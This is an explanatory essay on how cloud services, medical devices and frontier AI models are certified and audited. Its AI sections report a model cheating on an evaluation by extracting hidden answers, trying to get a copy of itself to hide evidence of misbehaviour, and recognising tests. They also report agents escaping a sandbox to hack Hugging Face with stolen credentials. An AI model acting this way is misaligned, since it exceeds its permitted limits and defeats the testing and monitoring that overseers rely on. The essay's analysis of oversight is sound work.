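A plan of action and milestones is a provider's list of known weaknesses, with a schedule for fixing them. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), which covers services approved under its older methods, tells providers to list each vulnerability separately and upload an updated plan every month. The agencies using the service are supposed to review each update.

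The playbook suggests that an agency ask the provider for the cause and a remedy if five or more high-impact weaknesses have been open for over 30 days, and demand a formal corrective action plan after 60 days. For moderate weaknesses, it suggests taking the same steps at 90 and 120 days if there are ten or more. A provider that does not carry out its corrective plan can face suspension and then revocation, after which the agency moves its data elsewhere.

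A provider could leave four high-impact weaknesses open for a year without reaching the threshold. Agencies can also choose which triggers to adopt, and an official who finds a deficiency may respond only by monitoring the provider more closely. Even if a provider deliberately manipulates its scans to avoid a trigger, the suggested minimum response is a corrective plan.

The playbook describes groups of agencies that treat a provider's request for an exception as approved if nobody objects within a set period. FedRAMP recommends two weeks.

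The first agency to authorize a service has no duty to monitor it for the others. FedRAMP checks only whether the yearly assessment is complete, the assessor recommends continued authorization, and the public listing is correct. The provider usually pays the assessor. FedRAMP later concluded that providers mostly used remediation plans to accept weaknesses for long periods.

### Who reads the reports

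In June 2026 GAO reported on how well four agencies oversaw their cloud providers. It examined two systems each at the State Department, the Transportation Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration.

| Practice | Fully in place | Partly | Not in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 systems | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response and recovery procedures | 3 systems | 5 | 0 |
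| Service agreement that defines, measures and enforces performance | 5 systems | 1 | 2 |

For one system, State could not show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports. Officials said a reorganization had moved the responsible teams. VA must, under its own policy, collect audit logs (records of system activity) from all its cloud services, but it gave GAO no evidence that it had done so for either system.

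A service agreement can let an agency penalize a provider without waiting for FedRAMP. When GAO asked for the agreement covering one VA system, officials pointed to websites with general terms, none of which included performance measures or a way for VA to enforce them. In an earlier review of 24 large agencies, GAO had found that 17 lacked guidance requiring a remediation plan when a provider broke its agreement.

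These results cannot be generalized to the whole government, because GAO reviewed only four agencies, chosen partly at random, and excluded those it had recently examined. The Transportation Department accounts for two of the three systems with full monitoring. The ratings also depend on what agencies could document, and most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems. But an agency that cannot show it read a provider's reports would have trouble penalizing the provider for what is in them.

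FedRAMP has also cut back its own monitoring. Contracts for about 80 contractors expired in early 2025, leaving about 18 full-time staff, and officials said the programme would wind down its monitoring role, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* reported that FedRAMP was cancelling its monthly meetings with approved providers. The cancellations began in February, about two months after it approved GCC High on condition of continued oversight. It is not publicly known whether they affected that product. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has "stayed within the performance metrics required by FedRAMP", so at least some of the conditions were probably measurable.

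### Studies of devices already on sale

The FDA also relies on evidence collected after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports can reveal a problem, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because many incidents go unreported and there is no count of the patients who had no trouble.

Section 522 of the device law lets the FDA order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after clearance. In 2012 it issued such orders for surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The agency had cleared these meshes by comparing them with older ones. Most manufacturers stopped selling mesh for this use instead of completing the studies.

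In 2016 the FDA moved the meshes into Class III, the highest-risk class, so the remaining manufacturers had to apply for premarket approval. In 2019 it ordered them to stop selling the meshes because they had not provided reasonable assurance that the meshes were safe and effective. The orders helped remove unproven products, but the process took seven years. Women who already had a mesh from a company that left the market never got the evidence that the company's study might have produced.

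A recall can act faster, but only after somebody has noticed the fault.

### Whether monitoring can replace a review

Supporters of conditional approval can fairly reply that monitoring shows more than a review could. A review describes a product at one moment, while a cloud service may change every week. Some harms, like those from mesh, take years to appear. A certifier that waited for complete knowledge would approve nothing and still miss faults introduced later.

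But monitoring mostly detects change, so it needs a reliable starting point. One trigger in FedRAMP's playbook is an increase of 20% or 10 vulnerabilities, whichever is greater, over the number at authorization. A service approved with 200 known vulnerabilities could add 39 more without reaching it. If reviewers never saw most of the system, the starting count may leave out most of its weaknesses, and a steady monthly count would not show that the system is secure.

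The scans also cover only the equipment on the provider's inventory. Most of FedRAMP's older approved services scan monthly, which FedRAMP now calls "insufficient" for the government's new rules on security updates. More frequent scanning should help with known kinds of flaw. But when a certifier approves a product it has not understood, the most useful condition is one that requires the producer to supply the missing evidence by a set date.

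### Liability for false claims

Companies can still be liable under the False Claims Act when certifiers and agencies do not enforce their own conditions. A company that knowingly makes false claims to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives employees who know about false claims a reason to come forward.

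The Justice Department won multiple cybersecurity settlements from companies in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*. In March the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, partly over its use of an outside email host without ensuring the host met security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's. In July the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies machines with security weaknesses while claiming the machines met recognized standards. Both cases settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

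The December 2025 indictment of a former Accenture product manager went further because it was a criminal case against an individual. Prosecutors say she falsely claimed that a cloud platform used by the Army and other customers had the required security controls. The charges include two counts of wire fraud and two of obstructing federal audits and carry a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud* (2025). She had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, when ProPublica reported on the case, and the allegations remain unproven.

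The alleged conduct ran from March 2020 to November 2021, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025). The indictment came four years later. Such a case may deter others, but it comes too late to protect agencies that relied on the claims at the time.

Liability also requires a false statement. A provider that truthfully says it cannot produce a diagram has not lied, however insecure its product is. The government can also weaken its case by approving a product despite known gaps. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. If the government pays in full while knowing that a company has broken a requirement, the court said, that is very strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. An approval that lists a product's deficiencies is fairer to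 buyers, but it could help the provider defend itself in a lawsuit over them.

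## What outside assessors of AI models can establish

The developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) normally decides for itself when to release it. Outside assessors may test the model beforehand and publish what they find, but none of them issues anything like a FedRAMP authorization or an FDA clearance. Because no certifier has to turn an assessor's report into a yes or a no, an assessor that cannot reach a verdict can say so, and the developer can still release the model.

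### Who tests the models, and who pays

One of the best-known assessors is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, another private assessor, looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer.

Governments test models too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with two government institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. It had also worked with METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It says outside teams apply their own methods, which gives them more freedom than a Common Criteria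 laboratory has.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies give it free access to their models, and donors fund it. A FedRAMP assessor, by contrast, depends on fees from the companies it examines.

But METR still depends on the companies' goodwill, because an assessor needs an invitation to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. In the earlier analysis of an assessor's incentives, *B* was the value of the business that a strict assessor risked losing. For METR, *B* is the value of the next invitation, which donors cannot provide.

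### METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was about to launch. OpenAI had let METR use the final version and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

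| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It instead judged the risk from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR therefore believed that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of "Critical", the higher of two danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework.

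Thirteen days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its public account of the model's abilities and safeguards, for the launch. OpenAI said that Sol did not reach even "High", the lower threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's published conclusion had covered only the Critical threshold, so OpenAI was claiming more than METR had vouched for. OpenAI ran its own tests and may well have been right, but a reader of both documents could easily think that METR had confirmed the stronger claim.

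On August 4, after Sol's launch, AISI revealed that agents running on the model had taken two unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. Both actions involved real accounts and services outside the test.

### What a developer can keep out of a report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before it was published. METR says the two organizations had an informal understanding that the review would only check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

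A company's review of an assessor's report can remove evidence without changing the conclusion. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's methods for assessing its downloadable gpt-oss models. METR's report originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, to show how the company had followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the edit, so readers at least know that some evidence is missing.

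Assessors can also choose to leave out some of what they could report. METR said it had omitted some unflattering claims from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. A reader's comment below the report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that a company could silently leave the exercise at any time. If a company with bad results had done so, the public would have seen findings only about the companies that stayed.

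*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow this time for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The case for waiting is weaker when the finding is that a company supervises its models badly, because attackers gain little from reading it and the public has an interest in knowing how long the problem lasted.

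### Models that recognize a test

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one in February 2026 and published Apollo's reasons.

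A model that can recognize tests may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Suppose that 10 of 100 models would deceive their users, and that a good test exposes 8 of them. Of the 92 models that pass, about 2% are deceptive. If the deceptive models usually recognize the test and behave, it might expose only 2 of them. Then 98 models pass, and about 8% of those are deceptive. A buyer learns very little from a pass in the second case, since 10% of all the models were deceptive, and the assessor may not know which case applies.

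Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. It might cheat in an exercise because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt, and then behave properly with real customers.

METR saw Sol reason about the test environment too, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, so METR thought the company would probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it.

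The argument is reasonable, but it means that a test can do little to reassure an assessor. Bad behaviour is still evidence against the model, but an assessor who sees good behaviour may have reason to doubt the test. METR's solution is to examine the company's training and monitoring, which it says "requires deep access to internal systems."

### What deeper access leaves unseen

Assessors can establish more with deeper access. In a progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) said that access inside companies had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and used other non-public material to check Anthropic's argument that this model, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In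 reviews like these, an assessor examines the developer's reasoning as well as the model's answers.

But even an assessor with every file would face the kind of opacity that nobody yet knows how to overcome. A model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can find the lines of ordinary source code that check a password and follow what they do, but no part of the weights contains a readable rule about when to deceive a user. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to some of its behaviour but cannot yet list everything it might do.

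Assessors rely on samples. If they run 5,000 conversations that resemble real use and never see a certain dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 6 conversations in 10,000. If users hold 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to about 60,000 cases daily. Assessors can find rare behaviour faster by searching for it deliberately, but then they can't tell from the results how often it would happen in ordinary use.

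A model's chain of thought gives assessors a partial view of its reasoning, and that view may be shrinking. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how design changes in its Astra model, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight. Such designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to the letter, OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor.

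The product also changes after the test. Developers adjust the model, its instructions and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage, Dreksler and others, whose proposals for AI audits appear below, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test. Representative Casar's letter says OpenAI apparently did not notice for several days. Such a delay counts against METR's optimism in June about OpenAI's monitoring, though one late discovery does not prove the monitoring was generally poor.

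OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had given METR and another assessor, Redwood Research, data for only a limited period. He also asked whether OpenAI had denied them anything they requested, though his question does not show that it had.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both sides gave public accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

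Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

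The public evidence does not settle which account is true. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and someone can break such a rule with good intentions. But the dismissals could affect later assessments either way. Assessors learn a good deal from employees, who know which records to ask for. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell assessors very little.

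### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research argued for putting assessors inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

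That September, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed this but warned that the evaluations might not achieve much if the companies gave evaluators too little access or ignored their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access on September 12.

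On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models and read selected tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides any request for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information.

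Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. However, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise, this restriction keeps some of the most important findings from the public. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

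Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publicly explain how that limits its conclusions. GCC High's assessors, by contrast, reportedly shared their doubts only in private.

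In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners for the pilots but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. METR's terms look among the freest. OpenAI intends to let it set its own priorities in examining misbehaviour from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz this looks much like contract work. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

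A dispute about scope followed within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. In November OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and training records for the first stage, and "selected" is open to interpretation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported other researchers' view that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo could use its right to explain its limits to publish an undetermined verdict and say why.

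### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of these assessments need to know how much each assessor had to take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

| Level | What the assessor relies on | What the assessor can claim | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Findings mainly about a particular system, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, this is the peak of current practice |
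| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Findings about risks across the company as well as in its models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Company-wide findings with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | The company has not deceived the assessor in any way that matters | No |

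An AAL-1 assessment relies on trusting the company, so even careful and honest assessors can be misled if the company hides something. Prosecutors accuse a former Accenture employee of staging misleading demonstrations for cloud assessors, which, if true, would have exploited the same kind of trust.

A higher level also does not mean that the model is safer. An AAL-2 assessment could establish with some confidence that a model is dangerous, while a safe model might have only an AAL-1 assessment. The same is true of the assurance levels in Common Criteria.

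METR's test of Sol seems to belong at AAL-1, since METR used OpenAI's interface and relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. The embedded pilots move towards AAL-2, because assessors can examine training records and internal tests, but the pilots may not reach that level while OpenAI selects most of what the assessors see.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work if governments and companies adopted its proposals. They therefore have a reason to make auditing sound useful, so their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach is fairly credible.

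### How this compares with cloud and device review

The most basic obstacle to understanding an AI model is that no developer can produce a diagram showing everything its model will do. Microsoft could in principle have drawn the diagrams missing for GCC High, since engineers had built each part of that system. An AI assessor who presses for more documents may learn much about the company's training and monitoring, but some doubt about the model will remain whatever the company discloses.

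Assessors already judge models partly by their similarity to existing ones. When its own measurement failed, METR relied on evidence that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This resembles the FDA's comparison of a new device with an older one, and it has the same weakness, because small differences can add up to a large one over a series of comparisons. METR's version is somewhat better because it also considers how fast the whole field is advancing, but that trend would give little warning of a model that broke from it.

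People probably depend less on a new AI model than they did on GCC High. The model has few outside users when assessors first test it, so holding it back would disrupt far fewer people than refusing GCC High would have. But the developer's own staff may already rely on it, and a delay costs the company sales while rivals release their models.

Some AI assessors refuse payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the developer still invites them, sets the scope and can decline to invite them again. Under Gujarat's new audit system, plants neither chose their auditors nor paid them directly, whereas no AI developer has given up choosing its assessors.

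Readers of a system card that names several outside assessors may also assume more independent checking than took place. If METR, Apollo and a government institute all work from material that the developer selected, each can miss whatever the developer left out. They do tend to ask different questions, so they are not just copying one another's conclusions as some cloud reviewers did.

The public record is better for AI models than for GCC High. Anthropic published Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI let METR report that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. FedRAMP's doubts about GCC High became widely known only because ProPublica obtained internal documents. But such disclosure is partly the developer's choice, and a developer may be less willing to disclose a finding that threatens an important launch.

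No outside assessor in these arrangements can set conditions on a model's release. Developers make promises instead, such as Altman's pledge of employee-level access. If a developer breaks a promise, the assessor can say so publicly, provided its contract allows it, or stop working with the company and lose what access it had.

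## What existing AI certificates and audit laws require

AI companies can already obtain several kinds of certificate, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to be audited yearly. None of these schemes lets an outside assessor stop the release of a frontier model. Most examine something other than the model, such as the cloud service it runs on or the company's internal procedures.

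### FedRAMP certificates for AI products

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, is the first company to earn a Class C certificate under FedRAMP's full 20x process, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government holds a Class B certificate. Nearly 100 more products, including one from Anthropic, have started the process.

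These certificates concern the security of the cloud service. FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators don't test whether a model invents sources or deceives its users, so a chatbot could run on a secure service and still give wrong answers.

That limit is reasonable, because agencies need to know that outsiders can't read what their staff type into a chatbot. But buyers can easily assume the certificate covers more than it does. Perplexity said in its announcement that it was committed to giving public servants accurate AI and called the certificate "another step in that commitment," although a FedRAMP certificate is not evidence of accuracy.

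Like other cloud providers, AI companies choose and pay their FedRAMP assessors. FedRAMP decides what to do about an undetermined finding. It says products with pilot certificates have "already seen wide-scale usage across government", although it lacks the data to show this. If one of these products later does badly in a full review, FedRAMP may face the same choice it faced with GCC High.

### The European Union's AI Act

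The AI Act requires the producer of a "high-risk" AI system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. Usually no outsider takes part. For example, producers of software that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness assess it themselves.

The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. A notified body must assess these unless the producer has fully applied the EU's official technical standards, in which case the producer may do the assessment. For AI built into a product that the EU already regulates, the producer generally follows the rules for that product, which may also require assessment by a notified body.

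The AI Act gives a notified body more power, on paper, than assessors have in any of the other schemes described here. It can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If other methods fail, it can ask for access to the model itself. It may issue a certificate only if the system conforms, so if it can't determine whether a system conforms, the system gets no certificate and the producer can't sell it. But the producer normally chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland.

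The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one aim was to give companies the technical standards before they must comply.

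The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the requirements begin, unless the producer significantly changes their design. Each delay therefore gives producers more time to get a system onto the market without an assessment.

### Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under separate rules for "general-purpose" AI, which have applied since August 2025. No notified body approves these models. Instead, most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which they can use to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign.

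Under the code's safety chapter, developers should have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. Developers choose the evaluators and must give them adequate access. They can go without outside evaluators if they look for qualified ones early and find none, which is possible because the profession is so small.

A developer may also skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. This resembles the FDA's comparison of a new device with a predicate. The developer must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, which is stricter than the FDA's rule for choosing a predicate. But small differences could add up over a long chain of such comparisons, as with the hypothetical surgical meshes.

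If an evaluation is inconclusive, the developer must allow a margin for the uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should not release the model if the risk is too high. The company that applies this cautious rule also profits from the release. The European Commission can overrule the developer and, since August 2026, fine it, but the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval.

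### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still release the model.

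New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also let New York's Department of Financial Services write rules and enforce the act.

The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. California's AI policy working group also recommended such audits, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Akerman concluded that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

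### Illinois's yearly audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law that also requires audits. Illinois was the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. An auditor who reports serious failures could still lose next year's contract.

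The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit provisions do not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the two disagree.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own framework. The developer writes that framework, much as a Common Criteria vendor writes its own security target. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, but almost anything would satisfy a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The prospect of an audit might encourage developers to make vaguer promises,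 although they have to publish the framework, so outsiders can criticize it.

The law does not mention a verdict of "undetermined". An auditor who could not see enough to reach a verdict can say so in the report, which must describe the methods used and the information reviewed. The developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it but may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material. The state also receives the redacted version, so officials may know less than the auditor about why the developer passed.

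The audit provisions do not require developers to wait for the audit before releasing a model. A developer could release a model in January and not receive the audit report until December, when it might already have replaced the model.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several states are considering another approach, licensing private organizations to assess AI. California passed the best-known example, SB 813, in September 2026. An early version would have let licensed organizations certify models and withdraw certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

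The final law contains neither provision. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire a verifier, and the law gives verifiers no right of access to a company that does. In a lawsuit, an audit done to the recognized standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

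Dropping the legal presumption removed a benefit that might have persuaded companies to volunteer, but it also removed a strong reason for developers to look for the most lenient verifier.

Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar anyone not registered with the state from selling AI audits meant to show compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

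Letting verifiers charge fees has a practical justification. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An assessor that refuses payment may still depend on resources donated by the company to do its work.

Other states have done less. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for private verifiers. Virginia has ordered only a feasibility study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026). A Minnesota licensing bill went to a House committee in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026).

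Congress could override much of this. A House draft released in June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also license private verifiers (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Performance monitoring requirement in Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on what Congress passes, Illinois's audits might never begin.

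### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Companies can also buy certificates that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To be certified, the organization must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and it hires and pays the certification body. Auditors visit, interview staff and read records, then return each year until the certificate expires after three years. They should not recommend a certificate until they have verified that the company has dealt with any major failure. If they cannot tell whether it has, the company should get no certificate. But the auditors are judging the company's management system. A well-run company could follow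 every procedure and still release a dangerous model, because the standard does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, written by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It requires a yearly audit and technical tests at least every quarter. Agents that meet the standard can qualify for insurance against some of the losses they cause. The company that makes the agent pays for the certificate.

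Insurance gives someone other than the buyer a reason to care whether the certificate is accurate, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent pays the claims. When the verdict is undetermined, the insurer can charge more or decline to cover the agent instead of treating it as safe.

An insurer cares only about the losses it has to pay for. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and its policy pays at most $5 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the insurer's expected claims are only $50,000. A premium of $100,000 would make this policy profitable, even though the expected harm is ten times the premium. Insurance therefore suits moderate, frequent losses, such as a customer service agent granting refunds it shouldn't, better than rare catastrophes.

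### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

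Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify.

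If half of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 9% of those users had posted an audit, but if only 20 employers used them, 90% had. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the law's effect is undetermined.

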